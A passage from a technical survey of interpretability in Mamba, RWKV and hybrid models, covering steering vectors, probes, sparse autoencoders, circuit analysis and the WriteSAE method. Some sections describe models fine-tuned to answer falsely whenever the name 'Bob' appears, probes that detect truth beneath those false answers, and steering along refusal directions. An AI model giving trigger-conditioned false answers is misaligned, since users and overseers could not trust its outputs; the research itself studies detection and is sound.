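Random directions of the same size succeeded in under 3% of trials. So directions in the state can control the next word, even in a hybrid model whose attention layers keep a separate record of the text. The effects of the two edits aren't additive here either, and in Mamba-3 combining them worked less well than the residual edit alone.

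Putting a word into the output is easier than getting the model to reason with it. On two-step questions, the edited models often produced the new idea itself. For example, if the edit replaced Einstein with Newton and the question asked for a first name, the model might answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the right new answer on 16 of 90 questions, and editing both places produced it on none.

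*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) changes the state by scaling how strongly chosen prompt tokens write into Gated DeltaNet layers, rather than by adding a direction. The aim is to reduce sycophancy. These layers erase the content stored under a key before writing to it, much as RWKV-7 does, so the method might also work on RWKV-7. No tests of the tuned lens, steering vectors or truth probes on RWKV-7 have been published yet.

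### Can a probe find the truth when the model answers falsely?

Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They made a separate version of each model for each of eleven tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and judging the sentiment of a review. The idea comes from earlier work on transformers by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose.

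They trained linear probes on the residual stream with easy questions from Alice's contexts, then tested them on hard questions from Bob's. The test is demanding because both the difficulty and the name change. A probe that had learned what is correct, rather than what the model is about to answer, would still give the right answer where Bob is wrong.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

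| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The contrast-pair methods compare two versions of a question with opposite answers, and the last two find a direction without labels. The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM's contrast-pair regression, but the scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71.

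Mamba's scores are slightly higher than the transformer's for every probe. I would give this difference little weight, because the scores vary far more between tasks than between models. In Mamba, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment, 0.73 on addition, 0.52 on squaring and 0.49 on modular addition. Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on hard modular additions in Alice's contexts, so it may not have contained the answer for the probe to detect. On squaring, Mamba scored 0.77, which suggests that the probe missed information that was in the model.

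Methods that train without labels are also fragile. When Paulo and colleagues trained one of them, contrast-consistent search, on all the contexts together, its score fell to 0.54 in both models.

In a related test, they used the probe outputs from all layers to detect when the model was in one of Bob's contexts. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the outputs for Alice's easy questions and flagged outputs far from it. This method scored 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba, slightly lower than the 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM.

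So Mamba's residual stream contains information about the right answer that doesn't appear in the fine-tuned output. It's still unclear whether the model computes the truth first and then changes it for Bob. One way to test this would be to steer along the probe's direction in Bob's contexts and check whether the answers become correct.

### Where should a direction come from?

The newest evidence on RWKV and hybrids comes from work on refusal directions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied how models recognise harmful requests. They tested Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6, several transformers and Zamba2, which mixes Mamba-2 layers with attention. They fitted a rotation that aligned one model's activations with another's. After this rotation, a probe trained on Llama-3.1 could separate harmful from harmless requests in all three other architectures.

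A rotation can't stretch or bend a space to make the probe fit, so this is good evidence that the models arrange the distinction similarly. But a shared direction doesn't imply shared coordinates, because a rotation could still connect the two models if a concept were on one coordinate in one and spread over thousands in the other.

Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusals with a difference of averages taken from a layer's own output, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream. When they took the difference from the accumulated residual stream instead, it mostly broke the text at the strengths they used. This could be one reason why the refusal vectors of Paulo and colleagues, which came from the residual stream, had so little effect, but the experiments differ in models, prompts and scoring.

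Adding a good direction to the residual stream worked about as well as adding it to the layer's output. This is expected in Falcon-Mamba, where the layer's output is itself added to the residual stream. The residual stream is therefore a good place to intervene, but it may be a poor place to look for the direction. It also contains the contributions of every earlier layer, so the average difference between two sets of prompts picks up anything else that distinguishes them.

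The results for RWKV-6 are weaker than those for Falcon-Mamba. They come from one trained model, the main steering test used 40 prompts, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that removing random directions also had a sizeable effect. In Zamba2, the direction had more influence in the Mamba-2 layers than in the attention layers. Steering worked no better as a safeguard than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe detected a harmful request.

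One of their measurements bears on channels. Inside Falcon-Mamba's layers, they trained probes for harmful requests on each of the quantities that control the recurrence:

| What the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Timestep Δ | 0.95 |
| B, which controls writing | 0.79 |
| C, which controls reading | 0.78 |
| The layer's output | 0.99 |

The timestep looks far more informative than B or C, but the comparison is uneven because the timestep probe uses thousands of numbers, one per channel, while B and C each have only 16, one per mode. More importantly, holding the timestep constant left refusals unchanged. As with the boundary heads in Mamba-2, a timestep can respond to something without being how the model acts on it.

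### How Mamba works out who received the necklace

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied in more detail how the 370-million-parameter Mamba performs one task, indirect-object identification. A typical prompt introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is Lucas, the friend who isn't giving. The model answers correctly about 96% of the time.

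Layers 0 and 39 of the model's 48 were bottlenecks. Patching in a layer's input from a prompt with different names changed the answer most at these two layers, and deleting their outputs harmed performance most.

In a third experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed every layer's convolution the values it had on a prompt with a different name, so that no layer could pass the right information between tokens. Then they restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. Layers 39 and 15 were in every final set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. So layer 0 seems mostly to process each token on its own, while layer 39 moves names between tokens.

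Layer 39 stores a name such as "Lucas" at the word after the name, not at the name's own token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first noticed this by comparing what each token writes to the memory with the memory's later contents. An earlier layer could have moved the name, so they patched the terms of layer 39's convolution one by one. The term that reads the previous token was the one that mattered, at the position just after the name.

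Transformers do something similar. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) summarises the circuit researchers had found for this task, in which some attention heads copy a name to the next position, others detect that a name has occurred twice and suppress it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. *Towards Universality* (2024) describes the same one-token delay when Mamba continues a repeated sequence. Neither that study nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could explain the delay, since the recurrence could in principle store a token immediately.

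Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then changed the stored name. They recorded layer 39's channel values after the convolution and SiLU, at the token following each name, and averaged 50 to 100 examples for each name and position. To replace Lucas with Mary, for instance, they subtracted one average and added the other:

x′ = x − average(Lucas) + average(Mary)

The model then preferred the intended answer more than 95% of the time. Replacing the whole vector with Mary's average worked less well, presumably because it also erased other information about the context.

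This is difference-of-means steering again, applied to channels just before they enter the recurrence. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take it as evidence that the memory stores names linearly, with each name adding its own vector. That is plausible, but the edit also changes Δ, B and C, which the layer computes from the same channels. Adding the vector directly to the recurrent state would be a cleaner test.

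Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they were much less compatible with averages from the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. The convolution can't have made this distinction, because in this model it reaches only two tokens back, and the third and fifth names both follow "and". Some earlier layer must already have marked the repeated names.

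Layer 39 passes on its result mainly at the last token of the prompt. In a reduced version of the model's circuit, cutting all the layer's outgoing connections except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The model apparently keeps the names in memory until one is needed, much as it does with the subject of a factual question.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso swapped the values of all 2,048 channels at once, so they can't tell whether a name occupies a few channels or most of them. This is unusually easy to investigate because each channel has its own convolution filter, and only a channel whose filter gives weight to the previous token can receive the shifted name. The trained weights therefore show which channels are candidates. A researcher could swap only the ten best candidates and compare the effect with that of random mixtures, as in the test suggested earlier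 for facts.

### Why the methods carry over, and what that leaves open

Like transformers, Mamba and RWKV have the one structure that these methods need, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The tuned lens also relies on each layer normalising its input, which both architectures do. None of the methods depends on whether attention or a recurrence moves information between tokens.

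The results of the tuned lens, probes and steering vectors don't depend on the choice of coordinates. If Q rotates the residual stream, a steering vector v becomes vQ and has the same effect. A probe's reading d·x equals dQ·xQ, and the tuned lens's translators can absorb the rotation. A concept that occupied a single coordinate would therefore get the same scores as one spread over all 2,560. The success of these methods shows that linear combinations of coordinates work, but a single coordinate is also a linear combination, so their success isn't evidence for or against meaningful channels.

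Inspecting the weights of these probes wouldn't test the channels either, because the weights belong to residual coordinates. A probe or steering vector can test the channels only if the researcher builds it from channel values, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did.

Some residual coordinates matter far more than others, however. Wang and Reid found one in Mamba-2 with 128 times the typical magnitude, and one in Mamba-3 with 172 times. Removing that coordinate throughout the middle layers changed every answer the model had originally got right, 37 in Mamba-2 and 32 in Mamba-3. The largest coordinates in the original Mamba and in Nemotron were much less dominant, and removing them left most answers unchanged. A coordinate that every answer depends on is unlikely to represent anything as specific as a city or a name. It may instead set the overall scale of the vector, which affects the normalisation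 in every later layer.

Such a coordinate can also distort the directions a method finds. At each layer and token of Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed up to ten directions chosen with the Jacobian lens, and 22 of the 37 answers survived. Removing ordinary coordinates with a similar share of the variance left 22 or 26, so the chosen directions seemed no more important than single coordinates. But the dominant coordinate had pulled many of the lens's directions close together. When Wang and Reid excluded that coordinate while constructing the directions, only 12 answers survived.

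This result favours directions over residual coordinates, but the experiment used only 37 questions. It also measured how much damage ablation caused, without testing whether each direction affected only one ability. The same kind of ablation in the recurrent state changed none of the 37 answers, even though directions in the state were the easiest to read.

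## What do sparse autoencoders find in Mamba's layer activations?

Probes and steering vectors can only find concepts that the researcher chose in advance, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find features that nobody was looking for. It is harder to tell whether these features reflect how language works or are quirks of one model. One way to test this is to look for the same features in a model with a different architecture.

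In *Towards Universality*, a group at Fudan University compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data (The Pile). Both models have 768 residual coordinates. The group trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer. This gave about 590,000 features across Mamba's 24 layers and 295,000 across Pythia's 12.

### Matching features by when they are active

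Comparing the directions of the features would be pointless, because coordinate 5 in Mamba has nothing to do with coordinate 5 in Pythia. The group compared the features' strengths instead. They ran both models on the same million tokens of web text, and for each Pythia feature they found the Mamba feature, in any layer, with the highest Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ (p − p̄)² · Σ (m − m̄)² )

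Here p and m are the two features' strengths on a token, p̄ and m̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens. The result is 1 if the features rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example with a Pythia feature that responds to animals and three candidates from Mamba:

| Feature | The | dog | chased | two | cats | Correlation with Pythia's | Jaccard score |
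|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Mamba's A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mamba's B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Mamba's C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Feature A is the match. It is half as strong as Pythia's feature everywhere, but correlation ignores scale. Feature B also responds to both animals and to nothing else, but because it responds more strongly to cats than to dogs, it has a lower correlation than C, which doesn't respond to cats and does respond to "two". A later study used the Jaccard score, which ignores strength. It divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is, so it ranks B above C.

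### How many features have a match?

Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best matches, and more than 30% had a match above 0.95.

For comparison, the group matched Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia model, trained from a different random seed, and got an average of 0.76. Replacing the second Pythia with Mamba lowers this average by only 0.02. The true gap may be slightly wider, because Mamba has twice as many SAEs as Pythia, which gives each Pythia feature twice as many possible matches. The group also trained a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia and got 0.81, so even two sets of features from the same model don't fully match.

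The features with the highest correlations are mostly simple, such as one that responds only to a particular punctuation mark or word ending. The group had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the ten passages where it was strongest, and features with higher ratings tended to have weaker matches. This is because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different instances of it, as B in the example above shows. Most of the Pythia features with correlations below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning.

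To correct for complexity, the group took each Pythia feature's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the second Pythia. A complex feature that scores 0.5 in both gets a difference of zero, so its complexity doesn't count against Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of the features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%.

A small difference shows that changing the architecture matters little more than changing the seed. The group goes further and concludes that the features with near-zero differences are present in both architectures. That doesn't quite follow, because a feature that scores 0.1 in both Mamba and the second Pythia also has a difference of zero, and neither model has it.

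Some of the matches would also exist between almost any two models with the same tokenizer. The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding, so a feature for the token "(" needs no further computation. A useful control would be to train SAEs on a Mamba with random weights and see how many matches remain. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) included a similar control for transformers, using a randomised Pythia-70M.

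Matched features also sit at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually has its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. When the group started from Mamba's features and searched for matches in Pythia, features in Mamba's first seven layers tended to match those in Pythia's first three. The group takes this to mean that Mamba uses more of its layers for simple features.

An appendix repeats the matching with a 169-million-parameter RWKV-4 model. The results were similar, but the correlations were slightly lower, which could be due to the SAE training. Nobody else seems to have published SAEs for RWKV's residual stream.

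These results suggest that the training text influences the features more than the architecture does. But the models also share a tokenizer and the task of predicting the next token, and the experiment can't separate these influences. Training one of the models on different text would help separate them.

### Single units don't match

The group also tried to match single units, comparing Pythia's feed-forward neurons with Mamba's activations after SiLU, and found almost no similarity. Mamba applies SiLU to both its channels and its gate, and the group doesn't specify which activations it used, but in both cases each unit is a single entry of the widened vector.

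This is some evidence against single channels, since a channel devoted to one common concept could have matched a Pythia neuron devoted to the same concept. But Pythia's neurons are poor reference points. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had earlier compared transformers that differed only in their random seed, and found that just 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts. If most of Pythia's neurons respond to several unrelated things, a Mamba channel with one clear meaning would have nothing to match.

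A fairer comparison would be between Mamba's channels and Pythia's dictionary features. A channel that represents digits should correlate strongly with a digit feature. Random mixtures of channels would be the baseline.

### Continuing a repeated sequence

To see whether the two models also use similar methods, the Fudan group looked at induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. After a sequence such as "A B … A", the model should predict B. In transformers, one attention head typically copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head finds the position marked with A and copies B from it.

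The group traced the corresponding process in Mamba-130M with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets the altered value affect the output only along chosen routes. They used 128 random sequences per condition, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. The table shows the change in B's logit, the score the model converts to a probability. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 8 divides B's odds by about 3,000.

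| What they patched | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|
| Layer 17's recurrent state, just before the second A | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Layer 20's recurrent state, same place | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Layer 17's channels after the convolution, at B | About 0 |
| Layer 17's channels after the convolution, one token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Layer 17's channels before the convolution, at B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Layer 17's channels before the convolution, at the first A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

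Layer 17 therefore performs most of the computation. It writes the pair A and B into its memory at the token after B, where its convolution still covers both, and writes nothing useful at B itself. When A appears again, the layer uses it to retrieve B. The algorithm is close to the transformer's, except that the transformer joins A and B at B's position.

The group describes the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but at the two longest distances, patching layer 12's state lowered the logit by about 2, more than patching layer 20's did. Mamba may rely partly on earlier layers to hold the pattern over longer distances.

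Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same delay for names in a larger Mamba, and Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) have since found it in much smaller models. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, they trained models from scratch on lists of pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9" and then asked for the partner of one letter. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution carried the letter past its number to the start of the next pair.

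Mamba probably doesn't need the delay. Models with a convolution two tokens wide also learned the task, even though the convolution at the token after the number doesn't reach back to the letter. Shortening the convolution to one token, or removing it, made the models fail. On a harder task, where the two members of a pair need not be adjacent, Mamba learned to use two layers instead of the convolution, much as a transformer does.

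The circuit is weaker evidence for dictionary features than it might seem. The Fudan group introduces it as a use of their SAEs, but the published experiments patch whole states and whole channel vectors. These experiments show that Mamba and transformers share an algorithm, but not that the matched features carry it out.

### Are 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a transformer's?

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reported much closer agreement. They concluded that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features have a strong counterpart in Pythia-70M. The two studies differ in almost every choice:

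| | *Towards Universality* | Nagaraj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M |
| Layers | All | One near the middle of each model |
| Features per SAE | 24,576 for both models | 12,288 for Mamba, 32,768 for Pythia |
| SAE training | Same method for both models | New SAE for Mamba, existing one for Pythia |
| Text | 1 million tokens from the web | 10 million tokens of Wikipedia |
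| Measure | Pearson correlation | Jaccard score |
| Comparisons | Second Pythia, second set of SAEs | None |

For each Mamba feature, Nagaraj and colleagues found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard score. These 12,288 scores all lay between 0.23 and 0.41. The researchers chose their category cut-offs after seeing this range and called every score above 0.35 "aligned", which included all but three features. They acknowledge that the cut-offs describe their data and aren't standards of alignment.

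Two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens score 0.35 if they share 519 of them, which is not close agreement. Even the best pair in the study disagreed on more than half of the tokens where at least one was active. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect matches that the Fudan group found for simple features, since two features that respond only to "(" should score close to 1. Part of the reason may be that Nagaraj and colleagues counted a feature as active at any strength above zero, treating very faint activity the same as a strong response.

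The scores could even arise without any shared meaning. If one Pythia feature is active on every token, its Jaccard score with a Mamba feature is the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. A Mamba feature active on 38% of tokens would score 0.38, whatever it represents. If most features in the Mamba dictionary were active about that often, nearly all would pass the cut-off. Nagaraj and colleagues report neither how often their features are active nor how random pairs score, so this explanation remains open. Shuffling one model's tokens and repeating the matching would test it.

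The differences in set-up make the result even harder to interpret. Pythia's larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more possible matches, which raises the scores. Mamba's smaller dictionary may force unrelated features to share an entry, which would probably lower them. The two SAEs were also trained with different procedures, and Mamba is nearly twice the size of Pythia. The 99.98% figure therefore adds very little to the evidence from the Fudan study, where the dictionaries were equal in size and the models were close in size.

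Nagaraj and colleagues also looked at the few features that fell below the cut-off. One Mamba feature responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and some capital letters, while its closest Pythia counterpart responds only to the line break after a time in a table. They hypothesize that Mamba's fixed memory forces it to combine rare formatting patterns. But this is a single pair, and the smaller Mamba dictionary could have the same effect. The hypothesis also concerns the recurrent state, whereas the SAE takes the residual stream as input.

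A different kind of autoencoder measures what the recurrent state loses. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* trained a second Mamba to reconstruct text from the first one's final state. With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction fell from 98.6% for texts of 4 tokens to 66.6% for texts of 256 tokens, and it was only 0.5% for 256 random numbers. This autoencoder doesn't learn a dictionary, so it has no features to match.

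### What a match doesn't reveal

A good match shows that two features are active on the same tokens, but the models may use them differently. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of this in *SharedSAE*. They trained a single dictionary for four transformers with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so feature 100 is the same dictionary entry for all four but has a separate direction in each.

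Descriptions of the shared features carried over well from one model to another, but the features' effects on the output were less consistent. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each feature influences a model's output, and the scores for two models had an average correlation of only 0.48.

They later froze the dictionary and fitted a new encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a recurrence related to those of Mamba-2 and RWKV. The frozen dictionary explained 97% as much of the variance in that model's activations as an SAE trained for it alone. So features learned from transformers can describe a largely recurrent model almost as well as features learned from the model itself. This supports the Fudan group's conclusion with a different method. However, a quarter of Qwen3.5's blocks still use full attention, and the new encoder was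 trained to fit the existing features.

Matching also can't show whether a feature lies along one coordinate, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the matches, just as it doesn't change a probe's readings. So Lan and colleagues used measures that rotation doesn't affect to compare how features are arranged in each dictionary, after pairing the features by correlation. The paired features of different transformers had similar arrangements, much more so than random pairs.

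### How to check whether features lie along single channels

No published study seems to have trained an SAE on Mamba's inner channels. The Fudan group and Nagaraj and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, and neither group reports how concentrated its features' directions are on single coordinates. The compressive autoencoder of Mohan and colleagues took a vector of 768 coordinates as input, and *WriteSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to the recurrent state.

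The measurement itself would be simple. A researcher could train an SAE on the 1,536 channels of one layer of Mamba-130M, after the convolution and SiLU, and take the direction w that the decoder learned for each feature. The effective number of channels in that direction is

N = (Σ wᵢ²)² / Σ wᵢ⁴

Bhattacharya used this formula to count effective modes. A direction along one channel gives N = 1, and one with weights (½, ½, ½, ½) gives N = 4. A direction of length 1 with a weight of 0.9 on one channel and tiny weights on the others gives about 1.5, while a random direction over 1,536 channels gives about 512. An N below 5 for most of the interpretable features would be evidence for single channels, and values in the hundreds would be evidence for distributed features.

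Two things could distort a measurement of how closely an SAE's directions line up with single channels. Channels with large activations tend to get large weights in many directions, so the researcher should first divide each channel by its standard deviation. The Adam training algorithm might also pull the SAE's directions toward single channels, as it may do in transformers. To check for this, the researcher could train a second SAE on a randomly rotated copy of the activations and rotate its directions back. If they still line up with single channels, the alignment comes from Mamba and not from the SAE's training.

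The first step for RWKV needs no new training, because the token shift already singles out axes in the residual stream. Computing N for the Fudan group's existing RWKV dictionaries would show whether the features align with those axes, but not whether they align with the channels of the time-mixing block.

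## Can learned features replace what a model writes into its recurrent state?

The dictionaries in the previous section describe the residual stream, which transformers have too. Mamba and RWKV differ from transformers in having a recurrent state, and in their newer versions each head's state is a table of numbers rather than a list. In May 2026, Jack Young published *WriteSAE*, a sparse autoencoder for such tables. Young tested its features directly by replacing what the model had written to the state at one token with a learned feature and measuring how much the predictions changed.

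Most of the experiments use Gated DeltaNet, which is related to Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 and serves here as a comparison case. The Qwen3.5 models combine it with ordinary attention.

### Why the shape of a feature matters

One head of a Gated DeltaNet layer updates its memory table S as follows:

S(t) = α·(I − β·k kᵀ)·S(t−1) + β·k vᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, α is the share of old content that the head keeps, and β sets the strength of the update. The bracket erases part of what the memory holds under the key k, and the last term is the write. Mamba has no such erasing step and adds its write directly, as *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) points out.

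The product k vᵀ is an outer product, which means that the cell in row i and column j is kᵢ times vⱼ. If k is (1, 2) and v is (3, 1), the write is

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State mode 1 | 3 | 1 |
| State mode 2 | 6 | 2 |

A query reads the table by taking a weighted sum of its rows. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), and (0, 1) returns (6, 2). Every query returns some multiple of v, so one write stores one value.

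A feature from a residual-stream dictionary is a single list, such as (2, 1). It has no rows for a query to weight, so it can't replace this table. An ordinary autoencoder could train on the flattened table, (3, 1, 6, 2), but most lists of four numbers don't form an outer product when reshaped into a table. For example, (1, 0, 0, 1) becomes a table that returns (1, 0) to the first query and (0, 1) to the second. That feature holds two associations, so no single write could have produced it.

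Young therefore makes every feature an outer product of two learned lists, a key part and a value part. A feature with key part (1, 2) and value part (2, 1) gives the rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). The query (1, 0) retrieves (2, 1) from this feature, (3, 1) from the model's own write, and (0, 0) if the write is missing. Each feature also takes less space, needing 256 numbers instead of 16,384 in a Qwen3.5 head with 128 × 128 cells.

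### The replacement test

Young trained the dictionaries on the memories of Qwen3.5-0.8B as it read 5,000 web passages. Each dictionary covers one head and has 2,048 features, of which 32 are active at a time. In the main head, which is in layer 9, only 316 features were in use on held-out text. One of these features responds to punctuation next to the numerals in a list, and another to pieces of names that the text has just introduced.

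The autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole memory after each token, not the latest write, and this becomes important when the test fails.

At each test position, Young took the strongest active feature and compared three changes to the memory:

- Replace the model's write with the feature, multiplied by its strength.
- Delete the write and put nothing in its place.
- Replace the write with a random outer product, multiplied by the same strength.

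The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with the change, p, and without it, q:

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. If the model originally gave "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and the change makes them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.6·log(0.75) + 0.4·log(2), or about 0.10 nats.

| Layer | Median KL, feature | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random | Feature beats deletion |
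|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The feature did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The result wasn't specific to the main head, since 15 heads in layer 9 averaged 89.3%, and the lowest was 82.6%.

The ordering is convincing, but "replace" is a strong word because the features recover only part of what a write does. Judging by the medians, substituting the feature for the write leaves more than a third of the damage from deletion in layer 9, and about 70% in the other two layers. In a related test on layer 9, deletion changed the model's top prediction at roughly two-thirds of positions, and substituting the feature still changed it at about 40%.

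The size of the damage is also uncertain. In the same head, Young deleted the write wherever one of the features most similar to the model's writes was active, and the loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. In another test, the median divergences for single features were below 0.001. These figures are hard to reconcile with a shift of about one nat from deleting a single write. The frequency with which the feature beats deletion is probably more reliable than the margin, because all three changes go through the same procedure.

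### Success without resemblance

The obvious explanation is that a feature works because it resembles the write it replaces. To measure resemblance, Young used the cosine similarity of the two tables. In the example above, the feature and the write score 0.99. Real features score much lower, and their scores barely predict success:

| Similarity to the model's write | Features | Feature beats deletion |
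|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 26 | 91.5% |
| 0 to 0.05 | 68 | 88.0% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 10 | 81.1% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 33 | 92.9% |
| 0.30 or more | 18 | 92.7% |

Features that point slightly away from the write can replace it about as well as the closest matches can. In Mamba-2, the correlation between a feature's similarity to the write and its success as a replacement was 0.008.

Part of the reason could be that a feature only has to match the write for the queries the model uses. Suppose the write has key (1, 0) and value (3, 1), and the feature has key (0, 1) and the same value. The two tables have no filled cells in common, so their similarity is 0, but the query (1, 1) reads (3, 1) from both.

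This can't explain every case. One feature that Young studied closely resembles neither the key nor the value of the writes it replaces, with similarities of 0.02 and 0.01, yet replacing the writes with it still works better than deleting them about 94% of the time. The feature is normally weak, and when Young scaled it up to the size of the model's write, it did about 13 times as much damage as deletion.

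The features might also succeed because they resemble what the head typically stores, regardless of the current token. The random control can't rule this out, because a random table doesn't resemble anything the head stores. Better controls would be the head's average write, its write at another token, or a different feature from the dictionary.

### Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and larger models

| Model | Median similarity of the aligned features | Feature beats deletion |
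|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.262 | 92.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |

"Aligned" features are the group more similar to the model's writes. DeltaNet, an older relative of Gated DeltaNet, has a memory that doesn't decay. Each result comes from a single head, except the first row, which covers three layers.

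In Mamba-2, the median divergence over 2,500 positions and 100 features was 0.97 for the feature, 1.62 for deletion and 2.32 for the random table. This is the best evidence so far that a learned feature can partly replace a write in a Mamba model, though it comes from only one head of a 370-million-parameter model.

In RWKV-7, the feature did worse than deletion slightly more often than it did better, over 6,591 positions. Young concludes that learned features work better than deletion in both Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, but the appendix contradicts this for RWKV-7. It also contains a claim of more than 89% across all sizes of Qwen3.5, which the 4B result rules out.

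RWKV-7 may be harder because its erasing and writing use different keys. In Gated DeltaNet they share a key, so everything except the decay combines into one outer product:

β·k (v − α·S(t−1)ᵀk)ᵀ

In RWKV-7 the same change takes two outer products. But the result comes from a single head with no follow-up experiments, so we can't tell whether the architecture, the head or the dictionary's training caused the failure. No other study seems to have tested learned features in RWKV's recurrent state.

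### Is Mamba-2's write diagonal?

Young argues that the form of the write determines how well a dictionary can match it, and attributes Gated DeltaNet's higher similarities to its outer-product writes and Mamba-2's lower similarities to its writes to a "diagonal" state.

The standard equations don't support this. In the update rule from Chen and colleagues given earlier, Mamba-2 adds the outer product of a column B(t) and a row x(t), which has the same form as k vᵀ. "Diagonal" normally describes how a memory decays, and the term doesn't fit Mamba-2 in that sense either. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) puts Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet in the same class, with one decay rate per head, and reserves the diagonal class for models such as Gated Linear Attention, which have a separate rate for each key coordinate.

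Young's formula for the diagonal write, diag(B)·x, also requires B and x to have the same length, but this Mamba-2 head has 128 modes and 64 channels. Elsewhere in *WriteSAE*, the Mamba-2 memory has 128 × 64 cells and the random control is an outer product, so the experiment probably did replace outer products. If so, the 88.1% is still valid, but the form of the write can't explain the difference between the two models, because both write in the same form. Other possible explanations include Gated DeltaNet's erasing step, the models' training and the choice of head.

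### Simpler ways to choose a replacement

Does the test need specially shaped features at all? Young tried two simpler methods.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. On three example features, the first component of the head's writes had similarities to the writes of only −0.22, −0.05 and −0.08, while the learned features came much closer. The minus signs don't matter, because a principal component can point either way. The comparison favors the dictionary, which can choose among 316 features, while the same component is used at every position. Letting the analysis choose among its first 316 components would be fairer.

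The second method trains an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened memory. At each position, it rebuilds the memory, takes the largest outer product in the result, and scales it to the size of the model's write.

| Model | *WriteSAE* feature beats deletion | Largest outer product beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 45.3% | 47.8% |

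The Mamba-2 figure is lower than 88.1% because it comes from an earlier run.

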